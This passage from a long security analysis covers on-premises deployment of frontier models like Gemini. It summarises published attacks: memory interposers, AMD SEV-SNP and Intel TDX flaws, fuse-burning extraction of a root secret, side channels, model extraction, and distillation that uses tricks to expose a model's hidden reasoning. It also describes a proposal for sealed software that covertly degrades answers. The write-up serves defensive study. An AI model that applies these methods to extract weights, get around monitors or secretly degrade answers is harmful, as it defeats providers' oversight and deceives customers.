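For the Gemini appliance, the value of such a proof depends on where the server is. If a bank rents a server in Cirrascale's data centre, Cirrascale can sign for the machine's location. Its signature gives Google some assurance because Cirrascale can supervise its staff and wants to keep Google's business, although a bribed employee could still reach the memory slots. If the server is in the customer's own building, the customer would have to sign. The customer is the party Google is worried about, so the signature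 would only confirm that this party has the machine.

An outside witness can vouch only for a server's condition on the day of the visit. Google's technician can confirm that the server is in a particular hospital and has no unexpected parts, but the hospital can open it the next morning without changing the chip's identifier or the certificate.

The stricter version of the TPM design could still help because it also checks the hypervisor. An owner who replaced the host software to carry out DDRop would have to defeat that check too. But the owner also has physical access to the TPM, so the check makes the attack harder without guaranteeing protection.

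More installations make the problem worse. As the Ritual employee's post observes about secrets in general, every additional operator who holds one is another place where it can leak. Suppose each of 100 sites has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% is a hypothetical figure, but the calculation shows why it isn't enough for a provider's sites to be secure on average. The provider has to keep the weights away from its worst customers or find protection that doesn't rely on the customer.

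### What a tamper-responding case would have to do

A case that erases its secrets when someone opens it could provide the missing evidence, because it would show that nobody has reached the memory slots since the provider closed it. To stop an interposer, a case would have to meet the following conditions:

1. It has to enclose the main processors and every memory slot. A rule that asks for tamper protection only where data is in plaintext, as the draft SL5 standard does, could miss the slots, because the data there is encrypted. These attacks succeed anyway.
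2. The provider has to arm it before the customer or a courier has access. Google would have to change its current installation procedure for the connected product.
3. It has to keep watching while the server is unplugged, since that is when someone would insert the board.
4. Opening it has to destroy a secret that the key server requires. The processor's attestation key would survive the opening of the lid, so the case needs a key of its own, and the provider's policy has to demand a signature from both.
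5. The case's signature has to name the processor inside it. Otherwise an owner with two appliances could open one and present the signature of the other.
6. The case's key must never pass through the server's main memory, where an interposer could expose it.
7. Only the provider may arm the case again after a repair.
8. An on-site key server needs the same protection, because it holds the secret that all of this is meant to guard.

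The fourth condition is easy to overlook. An alarm that only switches off the server and records a marker would remove the weights from memory, but an owner could still move the processor to another circuit board and try again. The marker helps only if the key server checks it before releasing the key. Driggers's description of the appliance doesn't make clear whether the key server does this.

No vendor seems to sell a case that meets these conditions for an eight-GPU server, mainly because of the heat. A designer could enclose only the processors and memory modules and leave the GPUs outside. The link from the processors to the GPUs is already encrypted, and the sealed package would still protect the weights in the GPUs' memory. Cooling would remain difficult because server processors also produce a lot of heat, but there are only two of them, compared with eight GPUs. On H200s, the unencrypted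 traffic between GPUs would remain outside the case, so this compromise would protect the weights better than the users' prompts.

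## Can the owner get in through software flaws or side channels?

An owner can also attack the appliance through software, without putting an interposer in a memory slot. The hypervisor and the start-up firmware run outside the protected virtual machine, so an owner who controls the host can replace both. In 2026, researchers with only this kind of control read protected memory and forged attestation reports on AMD processors. Google's researchers also published a flaw in Intel's TDX that let the host read everything in a protected virtual machine. Intel and AMD decline to fix interposer attacks, but they issue updates for flaws like these.

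### An attacker the chip makers promised to stop

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde note in *FABRICKED* that Intel and AMD both exclude the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor, from the parts a customer has to trust. AMD asks customers to trust only its hardware, its microcode, the firmware of its security processor and the virtual machine's own image. SEV-SNP should therefore withstand an owner who rewrites everything else.

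People pay for confidential computing because they don't want to trust the host, so attacks that need control of the host still matter. A reader commenting on a Tom's Hardware article about one of these attacks objected that security hardly matters once somebody has this much access. That is true of an ordinary server, where virtual machines have to trust the host anyway.

Two of the attacks, Fabricked and Mior, need a modified BIOS, and the motherboard used for Fabricked accepted one without a valid signature. AMD's optional Platform Secure Boot, which the researchers' test machines lacked, could be an obstacle on an appliance because it permanently ties a chip to firmware signed by the server's manufacturer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that most motherboard makers leave it off, although a few sellers of ready-built machines use it. A provider could require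 it, but Shen and Qin also found a way around it on AMD's Milan processors.

### StackWarp, Fabricked and Mior

AMD numbers its processor designs from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Milan is the Zen 3 server processor and the first with SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Made public | Processors | Success in tests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | 49–100% per attempt, depending on the target | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
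| Fabricked | April 2026 | Confirmed on Zen 5, patches for Zen 3 to Zen 5 | 100% | Firmware |
| Extraction of the root secret | May 2026 | Milan | Two methods, both successful | None planned |
| Mior | November 2026 | Confirmed on Zen 5, Zen 3 and Zen 4 untested | 1,000 of 1,000 | Security-processor firmware in August 2026, further firmware planned for December |

#### Moving a pointer inside the virtual machine

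The StackWarp attack changes what a protected program does without reading the program's memory. Many processors use hyperthreading, which runs two programs on each core at once. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (*StackWarp*) found an undocumented switch that lets a hypervisor on one half of a core shift the stack pointer of the program on the other half. The stack pointer marks where the program keeps its temporary data and the address it should return to after each subroutine. The hypervisor can choose a shift of up to 640 bytes.

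One of their targets was a private key for RSA, a common method of signing data. To save time, the software computes each signature in two halves, one for each of two secret prime numbers, p and q, and then combines them. Only the product N = p × q is public. If a fault spoils the half for p, the correct signature S and the faulty one S′ still agree in the half for q, so their difference is a multiple of q:

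q = gcd(S − S′, N)

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. In a toy example with p = 7, q = 11 and N = 77, the correct signature might be 25 and the faulty one 47. They differ by 22, and gcd(22, 77) is 11. Dividing 77 by 11 gives the other prime, 7.

Of 100 attempts, 49 gave a usable faulty signature. Each attempt took less than a tenth of a second, and the failures did not crash the virtual machine, so an attacker could try again. The researchers also logged in without a password in 7 of 10 attempts, gained administrator rights in 16 of 20, and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel in all 10. A sealed appliance may have no login to attack, but it still needs private keys.

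Disabling hyperthreading also stops StackWarp. AMD has a setting that keeps the core's other thread idle while a protected virtual machine runs. Attestation reports show whether the setting is on, so a provider could require it. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the setting because Linux's standard hypervisor did not yet support it.

#### Misleading the security processor at start-up

Fabricked and Mior attack the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. AMD's security processor fills in this table when the server starts, and the attacks stop the entries from arriving:

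1. A modified BIOS leaves the chip's memory-routing settings unlocked.
2. The attacker changes the routing so that the security processor's writes no longer reach main memory.
3. The security processor finishes without an error, although part of the real table is still blank.
4. The hypervisor fills in the table as it likes and gains access to protected memory.

In Fabricked, the writes disappear, while Mior sends them to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The ETH Zurich team believes that the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the right ones. *Mior* (2026) describes this as a software-only attack. It needs a suitable device in the server, but servers built for AI contain many graphics cards.

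Both teams then switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, as De Meulemeester and colleagues did with an interposer, and could read its memory. They also made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports that described a harmless one. On an AMD-based appliance, an owner could use such a report to obtain the model key without opening the case.

AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. Other attacks from ETH Zurich also interfere with the security processor's view of memory. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes how to make it write values that the attacker chose, and *Staleus* (2026) describes how to make its copy of memory differ from the main processor's. RMPocalypse, from October 2025, brings the total to five attacks in little more than a year, and a provider should expect more.

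Skyfall, made public in the same week as Mior, exploits the processor's cache instead of the table. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves some of its saved state in the cache. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to a shortcut that the processor uses to guess where data sits in the cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, although they had altered the test machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could step through the program until the key appears there. The attack could also expose a model key, since the processor has to handle that key when it decrypts the weights.

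### Comparable flaws in Intel TDX

The server that Google documents for Gemini has Intel processors, so the AMD attacks don't work on it. Zhang and colleagues repeated their search on an Intel Xeon with TDX and found no equivalent of StackWarp. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine how Intel checks its memory routing, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. Outsiders may have found fewer flaws in Intel's design partly because they can see less of it.

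Reviews done with Intel's cooperation found serious flaws. Google's review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), lists five vulnerabilities. The most severe, rated 7.9 out of 10, was in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. TDX checked the virtual machine's settings a moment before using them, and in between a malicious host could change "migratable" to "debug" and then read the whole virtual machine in decrypted form. This could happen after the virtual machine had passed attestation, according to Google's researchers, quoted in CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities*. The other four flaws leaked memory belonging to Intel's own TDX software.

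Microsoft had also reviewed TDX. Intel reports that this review confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's central guarantee that a virtual machine's data stays secret and unaltered.

Intel has fixed the flaws that Google found. The migration flaw may never have mattered for a single-server appliance, because it seems to affect only virtual machines that allow migration. The appliance doesn't need to move its virtual machine to another server, so Google can forbid migration. This would probably protect it even if the owner had a second server.

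Researchers outside these reviews have attacked TDX in other ways. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler, in which a hypervisor sends a virtual machine false interrupts, the signals that tell a processor to deal with an event. Heckler worked against both TDX and SEV-SNP, and Zhang and colleagues say vendors have since mitigated attacks of this kind. Rezabek and colleagues cite two others, TDXdown and TDXploit, which run a protected program one instruction at a time. This can reveal a key if the program's steps depend on that key.

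### A firmware flaw and a leaked root secret

After AMD fixed Fabricked, providers could protect themselves by refusing machines with older firmware, which can't sign reports for a newer version. AMD ensures this by hashing a root secret repeatedly to produce a separate secret for each version. In simplified form:

s(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to s(root)

H is the hash function, and v is the firmware version, up to 255. The secret for version 3 is the hash of the secret for version 4. An attacker who breaks into version 3 can therefore compute the secret for version 2, but can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 4.

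All of this depends on the root secret, and Shen and Qin extracted it from a Milan processor. They started with a flaw in code that AMD builds permanently into the chip. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details, and the researchers used it to run their own program on the security processor. That program could not read the fuses that store the root secret, but it could write to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, which makes it possible to work out the secret one bit at a time:

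1. Burn one of the 256 fuses.
2. Restart the server and derive the signing key again.
3. If the key has changed, the bit was 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1.
4. Continue with the next fuse.

At the end every fuse is 1, so the chip has lost its original secret. But the attacker has a copy and can use it to sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet written. In the other method, the researchers burned their own public key into the chip, which then accepted their firmware as if it were a newer version from AMD.

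AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But its remedy for that 2021 flaw doesn't stop this attack. AMD can't change code built into the chip, so it let verifiers recognise and reject old firmware. Anyone with the root secret can get around that by signing a report for new firmware.

Each chip has its own root secret, so stealing one does not expose the others. But a verifier can't tell which chips' secrets have been stolen, and the owner of an appliance has plenty of time to restart it 256 times. A cautious provider would have to refuse all Milan processors. Shen and Qin showed the attack only on Milan and suggest write-protecting the fuses in future chips.

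### Patching an isolated machine

Google installed the fix for Fabricked in its own cloud, and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* tell customers they don't need to do anything. For an air-gapped appliance, the chip maker passes a fix to the server's manufacturer, and somebody has to carry it into the building and install it. Google and Cirrascale do not seem to have said who does this for Gemini, or how long a machine may run without the fix.

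The provider does not have to trust the person who installs the firmware, since the next attestation report shows the version. However, the model won't start if new firmware is installed before the verifier has its measurements, or if the verifier rejects the old version before the update is installed. The safest order is to have the verifier accept both versions, install the update, and then withdraw the old version.

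The verifier also needs up-to-date information about which versions are unsafe. Intel provides this through TCB Recovery, which lets verifiers check whether a machine has the latest updates. Intel distributed the fixes for Google's TDX findings between September and December 2025, but planned to start TCB Recovery only after its public advisory of 10 February 2026. A verifier that relied on Intel alone would presumably have accepted the old version until TCB Recovery started. A provider that knows about a flaw can require a newer minimum version earlier. Google is in a good position to do this, because its researchers found these flaws and took part in the work on Skyfall and DDRop. Someone still has to deliver the new minimum to an isolated site by hand, as with revocation lists.

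How long an outdated machine can keep the model depends on two intervals:

longest exposure = time until the new policy arrives + time between attestation checks

If a new policy arrives every 90 days and the software must pass attestation again every 30 days to keep running, an outdated machine could hold the weights for up to 120 days after a fix appears. AMD released its later StackWarp patches in October 2025, and the researchers published the attack 76 to 106 days later, on 15 January 2026. In the worst case, the site would be exposed for two to six weeks while the attack code was freely available. If the software checked attestation only at start-up, the exposure would last until the next restart.

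Fabricked and Mior both have to interfere with start-up, which gives an attacker less time. To use them, an owner must restart the machine and request the model key again, and a verifier with the new policy will refuse the request. StackWarp and Skyfall work on a virtual machine that is already running, so regular checks matter more against them.

Administrators can load AMD's microcode fix for StackWarp while the server runs, but a new BIOS takes effect only at the next start. Researchers sometimes publish a flaw before every fix is available. Mior became public in November, when AMD was still planning to send server makers part of the fix in December. If the August firmware was not enough by itself, even a site that installs every update immediately would have been exposed for some weeks.

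### What timing and power use reveal

NVIDIA's promises exclude side channels such as timing, power use and radiation. These channels usually leak data slowly, so short secrets such as keys are the best targets.

AMD describes one example, PowerHooK, in which researchers extracted parts of an AES key from protected virtual machines by monitoring the processor's power readings. They made the processor repeat the same code until the faint signal stood out. AMD considers this a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities and says it requires access to the power-measurement interface. If a similar attack revealed the model key, the owner could decrypt the copy of the weights that the appliance probably stores.

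Timing attacks between GPUs have revealed much less. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a program on one GPU that repeatedly timed its own reads from main memory. The reads slowed down slightly while a language model on another GPU was sending data through the same memory controller. The researchers estimated the length of the model's answer from how long the slowdown lasted, and their estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). They could also tell with up to 95.5% accuracy whether the model had refused a request, if its refusals were shorter than its normal answers.

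The method failed on about a third of new runs. It also found no usable signal in a production-style system that sent data in short bursts. Connecting the GPUs to separate memory controllers almost eliminated the leak.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses data in the CPU's memory and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. Users in separate partitions of the GPU share these counters and the driver that responds to them. By timing the moves, the researchers identified which language model another user was running with at least about 90% accuracy, and estimated the number of tokens it processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens. NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue because the leaked information is coarse.

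Both studies attacked ordinary processes or containers that shared an operating system, not confidential virtual machines, and neither recovered prompt text or weights. On an appliance that gives all its GPUs to one protected virtual machine, an outsider has no GPU from which to take measurements. The owner can probably learn an answer's length more easily from network traffic.

A covert channel can carry more, because a program on the victim's side deliberately sends data by creating slowdowns. Both teams built one, and their speeds show why keys are at greater risk than weights:

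| Covert channel | Speed | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | About 12,700 years |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | 8,500 bits per second | 0.03 seconds | About 30 years |

To use such a channel, an attacker would first have to get a program into the provider's approved image, which a malicious employee of the provider might manage. An owner who had already broken into the virtual machine wouldn't need the channel, because they could copy the weights directly.

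### Radiation from the GPU

A GPU also emits faint radio waves that depend on the numbers it is processing. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used these waves to extract weights from the tensor cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that do most of a language model's arithmetic. They held a probe directly over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, while it ran an image-recognition network with two layers of 32 small filters each.

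Each weight in this network has 8 bits, so the attacker can test all 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker calculates the result the chip would produce from a known input and predicts the strength of the signal. The value whose predictions best match many recordings is probably right. Horvath and colleagues needed fewer recordings than earlier researchers because they modelled groups of 32 calculations that run together and combined several calculations that use the same weight.

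They also recorded an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, while it ran a language model, and detected a signal from 100 centimetres away through glass. They call this part exploratory. It shows that some information escapes at that distance, but it does not come close to showing that anyone can copy a large model.

Neither chip offers NVIDIA's confidential mode. It probably wouldn't have helped much, because a protected GPU still computes on plaintext. An appliance's owner can open the case and hold a probe against a GPU, so distance from the chip would not protect the appliance.

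The attack's need for known inputs is a greater obstacle. The owner of a Gemini appliance can type any prompt, but the model first converts the text into numbers using its secret weights, so the owner doesn't know the inputs to the calculations that the attack has to analyse. A frontier model also has many millions of times more weights than the test network, spread over several GPUs that each do far more work at once.

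A customized open model would be an easier target. Companies often adapt such a model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged. As Horvath and colleagues point out, an attacker who downloads the public model only has to extract the extra weights. A bank that runs its own adapted model on an appliance may therefore be more vulnerable to this method than Google is.

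## What can be copied or misused through normal use of the model?

An attacker with permission to query the model can get something of value out of an appliance without breaking its hardware. Encryption protects the weights, but the answers have to reach the user in readable form. An attacker who collects enough answers can try to recover some of the weights, which is called model extraction, or train a second model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. Distillation produces similar behaviour from different weights.

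### One layer of a commercial model for under $20

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They had OpenAI's permission and used the same interface as any paying customer.

The last layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

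z = W · g(p)

Here g(p) is the internal list of h numbers for the prompt p, W is the layer's table of weights, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a toy model with h = 2 and three tokens, the third score might always be the sum of the first two. Three prompts might then give (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (5, 2, 7), and a few such lists are enough to see that each depends on only two independent numbers. With babbage, new lists added no independent information after the first 2,048, so h is 2,048. A standard calculation then gives W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns that the rest of the model could cancel out.

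OpenAI's interface showed scores only for the five most likely tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised four tokens at a time until they had scores for the whole vocabulary. They estimated that extracting the last layer of a larger model, one version of GPT-3.5-turbo, would cost about $2,000, but chose not to do it. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

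Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer. In LLaMA-65B, an open model on which they tested the method, that layer contains about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Nobody seems to have published a full extraction of a frontier model since then. An owner who wants the weights would do better with an interposer than by querying the model.

### Training an imitation

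Distillation is a more practical way to copy a model. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" to reproduce them. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors covertly distill them.

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

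Only Anthropic has the logs behind these figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general picture in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and says they extracted billions of tokens from American models. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The agencies list several Gemini models among the targets, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one Google documented for its connected appliance in June.

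A student model trained on a teacher model's answers doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, and it can pick up dangerous skills from harmless answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many ordinary coding answers may learn skills that also help with cyberattacks. A filter that blocks only dangerous questions would let those answers through.

The most valuable training data is the model's reasoning, the intermediate text it writes before answering. Developers hide or summarise this text, and distillers try to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking it to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made this much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI's automated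 attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, but in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

### 864 million tokens a day

Suppose an appliance produces 10,000 tokens per second around the clock:

10,000 × 86,400 seconds = 864 million tokens per day

If an average exchange produces 2,000 tokens, one machine could generate 432,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, it could match the volume of most of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report within two months.

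| Company, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Time on one appliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 350 days |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 53 days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 28 days |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 8 days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 22 hours |

On an isolated machine, Google would see none of these exchanges. The customer would pay little beyond electricity for the extra tokens, since Dell advertises use "without limits, tracking or surprise costs" under its flat licence.

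A distiller may still prefer the cloud, because an isolated appliance keeps the same model until somebody replaces it. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But an older model can also attract distillers if its safeguards are weaker. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's top public model, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 for this reason. An appliance that has missed a year of safety updates would be similarly vulnerable.

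### What Google gives up behind an air gap

#### Monitoring and bans

Anthropic detects distillation mainly by comparing accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, reveal a campaign. A provider can't make this comparison if the requests never leave the customer's building. It also can't close an individual user's account there.

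These controls are far from perfect in the cloud. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. This is harder with an appliance, because the buyer has to sign a contract, buy a listed server and admit a technician. Nobody could do that under thousands of false names, but a single front company might manage it. Anthropic says MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

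Even an honest customer could become a source of conversation records. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A bank that has to archive its employees' conversations with a model builds up the same kind of data, and a thief could steal and sell it.

Monitoring also matters for other kinds of misuse. Anthropic describes scientists who used Claude to design toxins, mostly for stated medical aims. Its filters let most of this through by design, because a technical question doesn't show whether someone wants a painkiller or a weapon. Anthropic concludes that a provider also needs evidence about who the user is and some retained data. Google can check an institution before selling it an appliance, but afterwards it has no data that would reveal a change of purpose.

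#### Fixes and recall

A provider can't cut off an attacker who experiments offline. Anthropic caught one company sending over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. On an isolated appliance, the provider wouldn't learn which tricks worked, so it couldn't block them. If a customer had been running GPT-6 Astra offline, the weakness that OpenAI reduced from 54.0% to 0.2% would have remained until someone delivered the update.

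If a model turns out to be faulty, for instance because it gives dangerous advice in some situations, a cloud provider can withdraw it in minutes. For machines that never connect, the only method Driggers described to VentureBeat was replacing the whole server. Google would have to contact every site and rely on the customer to stop using the model until the server was replaced.

### The customer's reasons for wanting no monitoring

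Anthropic's September report also shows why a ministry might insist on an air gap. The report describes a scientist's grant application, live credentials for a Russian government database, and surveillance footage of one man in Chengdu. Anthropic argues that AI companies see threats that even governments do not, and that sharing what they see helps protect the public, but a foreign government could reasonably regard the same access as espionage.

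Ordinary customers have similar concerns. A law firm's duty of confidentiality still applies when its AI supplier is checking for criminal use, and an investigator who reads a suspicious prompt learns its contents even if the suspicion was wrong. Google sells the air-gapped version to customers who want this privacy, so wanting it isn't a sign of evasion. The provider therefore needs controls that work without reading the prompts, or at least without sending them anywhere.

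### Limits, filters, logs and licences

Some controls rely on paperwork, but the provider can build others into the software that the hardware measures at start-up. The owner can't remove those without failing attestation.

| Control | What it could do offline | Public evidence of use for on-premises Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit inside the protected software | Slow down distillation | None; Dell advertises unlimited use |
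| Local safety filter | Block some dangerous requests and attempts to extract reasoning | Google's terms mention filters that customers may be able to change |
| Sealed log | Let an inspector find misuse later | None |
| Expiring licence | Stop a machine whose owner refuses updates | Subscription terms, but no documented automatic cut-off for air-gapped machines |
| Contract | Allow penalties and inspections | Detailed terms for Google's air-gapped product |

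#### A limit that honest users would not notice

A company with 5,000 employees who each use 10,000 tokens a day needs 50 million tokens a day, about 6% of the example server's capacity. With a daily limit at that level, matching Alibaba's campaign would take more than 16 years, but matching Xiaomi's would take only 16 days, so a limit is much better at stopping large campaigns than small ones. The limit would also frustrate customers who run AI agents all night. The software has to keep its count of tokens used in tamper-resistant storage, so that the count survives restarts and the owner can't reset it by restoring an old copy of the drive.

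The token allowances in Cirrascale's management software only divide the machine among staff. They don't restrain an owner who wants to copy the model.

#### Filters without updates

A local filter can use some of the same methods as a cloud filter. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier, a program that checks whether a request is an attempt to extract reasoning, combined with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The classifier could run inside an appliance, but the bans would have to apply to accounts that the customer's administrator creates, and an administrator who is helping the attacker can create more.

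False alarms are also a problem. Anthropic says its classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. On a machine handling 100,000 legitimate requests a day, that rate could still block up to 100 of them, with nobody at the provider to review the mistakes.

#### Logs that reveal only totals

A sealed log would record use in encrypted form for an inspector to open later. A full record of prompts would defeat the customer's purpose of keeping them private, but the software could record only daily token counts, the number of filter alarms and how repetitive the requests were. The customer could read this summary before carrying a signed copy out of the building. The summary would probably reveal a month of use at full load, but not a few dangerous questions.

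NVIDIA's reference architecture doesn't provide for this. NVIDIA says the customer should not have to trust the model provider with operational logs, so a provider that wanted a summary of them would have to negotiate for it.

#### Licences that run out

An expiring licence lets the provider recall a faulty model, though slowly. If the software needs a new signed permit every 90 days, the provider can withhold the next one, and the model will stop within 90 days even if the customer ignores the warning. The provider could also require a usage summary before issuing each permit. As with revocation lists, the software needs a trustworthy clock, and a permit that arrives late could stop the machine.

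#### Google's contract

Google's terms for its air-gapped product rely heavily on customers' promises. Customers may not use the model's answers to build a competing product or to create models similar to Google's, and may not reverse-engineer the software or extract its components. They must also keep the hardware in secured rooms, escort visitors and promptly report any breach. Google may suspend the service if it suspects copying, but it would rarely have grounds for suspicion behind an air gap, and someone on site would have to carry out the suspension. A "Reporting Verification" clause in the main agreement also applies to the security duties, and presumably gives Google some right to check compliance.

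Some of the promises are also hard to enforce because the vendor can't see how customers use an isolated appliance. Google forbids clinical use of its generative models, for example, but it would have no way of noticing if a doctor asked a hospital's isolated appliance about a patient's treatment.

The terms also limit Google's generative models to a "Google-Operated Solution". If Google's staff run the machine, they could install fixes promptly and notice a suspicious load without reading prompts. Customers who run the software themselves have 30 days to install each new release, although the terms apparently don't let them run Gemini this way. It is unclear how Cirrascale's appliance fits these terms, since Cirrascale or the customer seems to do most of the daily work. Cirrascale may have a separate agreement with Google.

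### Bugs in the software that reads the prompts

A bug in the serving software could expose weights or prompts even when the hardware works as designed. NVIDIA excludes such flaws from its guarantees. Anyone who takes control of the software has the same access it does to the decrypted weights and readable prompts.

Cirrascale advertises multimodal use, which means the appliance accepts more than text. Each format needs a program to decode it, and decoders have a long history of memory errors. If a decoder writes past the end of its buffer when it opens a malformed image, an attacker could craft an image that makes it run the attacker's code. That code might then read other users' conversations or copy the weights, and the machine's measurement would stay the same.

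An ordinary user could try to attack the service with malformed files, but the owner has more opportunities to do so. The owner can send millions of them, watch which ones crash the service, and restart it each time. A cloud provider would probably notice the crashes and investigate, but an isolated machine doesn't report them to anyone outside.

NVIDIA recommends making the protected software as small as possible. Its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes an operating system with most of the usual programs removed, which leaves an attacker fewer flaws to exploit. The provider can also run the decoders in a separate virtual machine that has no access to the weights.

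Limiting outgoing data would also help. At about four bytes per token, 10,000 tokens a second is only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take 289 days to leave the machine, compared with 80 seconds at the full speed of one of the documented server's ports. But the program that enforces the limit must be out of reach of both the hijacked software and the owner, so it needs its own protected virtual machine.

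### Can the customer trust the sealed software?

The owner can't inspect the sealed software, which might leak users' data or, as NVIDIA points out, try to break into the host.

In one such leak, according to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. One user, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, unknowingly exposed internal code and live passwords to an American company. These were cloud services, and an air gap would have prevented the forwarding. A connected appliance might not prevent it, since its owner can see how much data leaves the machine but usually can't read it.

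An air gap doesn't protect a customer from software that deliberately gives worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen data is less useful. If a provider built this into a sealed appliance, a bank whose repetitive requests looked like distillation could receive slightly worse answers for months without seeing an error message, and the provider wouldn't know about the mistake. There is no public sign that Gemini's on-premises software does this, but a buyer could ask Google to rule it out in writing.

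Customers can test for some faults themselves by regularly asking the machine the same set of questions and comparing its answers with known good ones. This could reveal a bad update or a general loss of quality. It would probably miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and a source-code audit might also miss that behaviour if it came from the weights.

Contracts give limited protection against faults, especially during a preview. Under its terms for air-gapped products, Google provides preview versions "as is" and normally caps its liability for them at $25,000 or less. The terms also say customers should not process personal data with a preview unless Google has said otherwise in writing. Cirrascale began offering its appliance as a preview in April, so if its contracts follow Google's terms, a hospital trying it then should have kept patient records off it.

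## What would protection against the most capable attackers require?

A provider that installs its model on customers' premises has to decide which attackers it will try to stop. RAND, an American policy-research institute, published a report on securing model weights that gave AI developers a common scale for this decision (RAND, 2024). Its researchers consulted about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop.

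| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No unrestricted copying even by staff, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data, four layers |
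| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND calls a layer independent if it should hold even when all the others fail. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements that nobody has tested against a real intelligence agency.

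RAND considered on-premises deployment, but wrote its measures mainly for developers that defend their own sites. An appliance's owner has physical access to it from the start. A bribed technician with a $200 interposer may therefore have a better chance of stealing the weights than a capable state that attacks a guarded data centre over the internet.

### RAND's conditions for confidential computing

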